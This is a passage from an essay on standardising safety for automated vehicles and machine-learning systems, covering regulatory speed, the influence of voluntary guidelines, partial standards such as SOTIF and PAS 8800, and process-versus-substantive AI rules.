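Laws are not always slower to change than standards. Ullrich and colleagues trace how Florida required a licensed person in the driver's seat during tests of automated vehicles in 2012, stopped requiring that person to be in the vehicle in 2016, and dropped the licence requirement for fully autonomous cars in 2019. The state changed a binding rule twice in seven years, about as long as ISO took to produce one new edition of ISO 26262.

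But both Florida changes relaxed a rule, and the SOTIF revision mostly added to a text companies already accepted. Removing an established requirement, or replacing it with a stricter one, may be much harder. In the password case, companies had built the rule into their software and audits, and a manager who dropped it risked blame for the next break-in.

Three or four cases cannot establish a general pattern. Researchers could collect a larger sample of discredited methods and record when the first good evidence against each appeared, when the committee changed the standard, and when most companies stopped using the method. If most companies usually stopped within two or three years of the first good evidence, the danger of writing a weak method into a standard would be modest. If they usually took ten years or more, committees would have good reason to put new methods only in documents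 that expire.

### Whether non-binding documents change behaviour

The proposal for guidelines assumes that companies will use them but still feel free to depart from them, and neither is certain.

A document can gain legal force without any change to its text. In June 2020 governments adopted UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves in slow motorway traffic. It requires the people who assess these cars' safety to be competent in ISO/PAS 21448, a specification that was then 17 months old and still provisional. Carmakers seeking approval had to satisfy assessors who knew that specification. Federal password rules also spread to companies that had no legal duty to follow them.

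Other voluntary commitments have a less certain effect. In 2025, 12 AI companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, though a company can publish a plan without changing what its engineers do. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on whether these work in the long term is limited.

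This creates a difficulty for Ullrich and colleagues. Guidelines with little influence will not make trained models much safer, while guidelines with strong influence may steer research nearly as much as a binding rule would. Even influential guidelines have an advantage over binding rules, because a developer with a better method can depart from the text and explain why. But a small supplier may not have that freedom if its customers write the guideline into their contracts.

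Researchers could use PAS 8800 to measure the effect of setting standards while research questions are open. They could compare carmakers' test records from before and after its publication in December 2024 to see whether the companies added missing groups of pedestrians to their data or ran new kinds of tests. Comparing carmakers with makers of similar systems in other industries would help separate the document's influence from general progress. Interviews with research teams could show whether they abandoned promising methods that did not fit the document.

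### Whether a partial standard is safer than none

ISO 26262 was a partial standard for automated functions long before ISO published anything on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It still addressed broken sensors and faulty code, so few people would argue that cars would have been safer without it.

An incomplete standard is dangerous when a developer or customer does not realise what is missing. Adler and Klaes point out that a conventional standard leaves its assumptions implicit, so an auditor can tick off every item without noticing that the list assumes a simple safety function in a well-understood setting. A company that applied the 2019 SOTIF specification to a driverless car could have followed every recommendation and still missed hazards that arise only when nobody is at the wheel, although the specification did warn readers about its scope. Adler and Klaes suggest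 writing an assurance case on top of such a standard to make the missing steps visible.

Requiring passwords to expire was a worse kind of partial rule, because it probably gave organisations a reason to neglect better protection. A required test for pedestrian detectors could do similar damage if a team spent most of its budget on passing it and so collected fewer night-time recordings.

Accident statistics would take years to settle this question, but an experiment could produce some evidence sooner. Researchers could plant known flaws in several trained detectors, such as a lack of wheelchair users in the training images, and ask two groups of assessors to examine them, one using the draft standard and the other its own judgement. If the standard is useful, the first group should find more of the flaws. If it mainly makes assessors more confident that the detectors are safe, the committee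 should withdraw it or narrow its claims. No committee described in the public material on the new standards has reported such a trial.

### Whether process requirements can come first

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two types. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but not a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

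They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering the most capable models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

One argument for requiring companies to document risks is that they otherwise have a reason not to. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers, because an opponent in court can use the documents against them. An engineer's email about a possible design flaw may help make the product safer, but it may also help a victim sue. If companies must document risks, they can no longer protect themselves by having no records.

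Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of the work. This reply is less convincing for small companies, which have made no such promises and have fewer people to write reports. The second objection is that the documents will lead to stricter regulation later. They respond that evidence is meant to persuade policymakers, and that stricter regulation would follow only if the information did so.

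The distinction is useful, but for machine learning it does not always separate settled questions from open ones. Reporting crashes and verifying a data set both look like process requirements. A company can report every crash within ten days without solving any research problem, but before it can show that it has verified a data set, someone must decide how many images of each group are enough, a technical question that researchers have not answered. A committee could sort its draft clauses by asking whether a competent team can comply with each one using existing methods.

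Two cases suggest that process requirements can be worthwhile even before the technical questions are settled. The US road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, although the country has no federal technical standard for the safety of trained driving models. Those reports let outsiders check many of the crashes behind Waymo's comparison with human drivers. In SOTIF, carmakers agreed on how to search for dangerous scenarios before they had agreed on how to measure how many remained undiscovered. The EU's first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, may become a third case, but it is too new to judge.

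The case for early process rules depends largely on whether anyone uses the information they produce. Researchers could count how often the crash reports, and the incident reports that AI companies now submit under the EU's code of practice, lead a committee to add, change or remove a technical requirement. Regular changes would suggest that early process rules help committees find out what the later technical rules should contain. If almost no committee changes anything after several years of reports, the rules will mostly have produced paperwork, and the argument for adopting them before the technical questions are settled will be much weaker.
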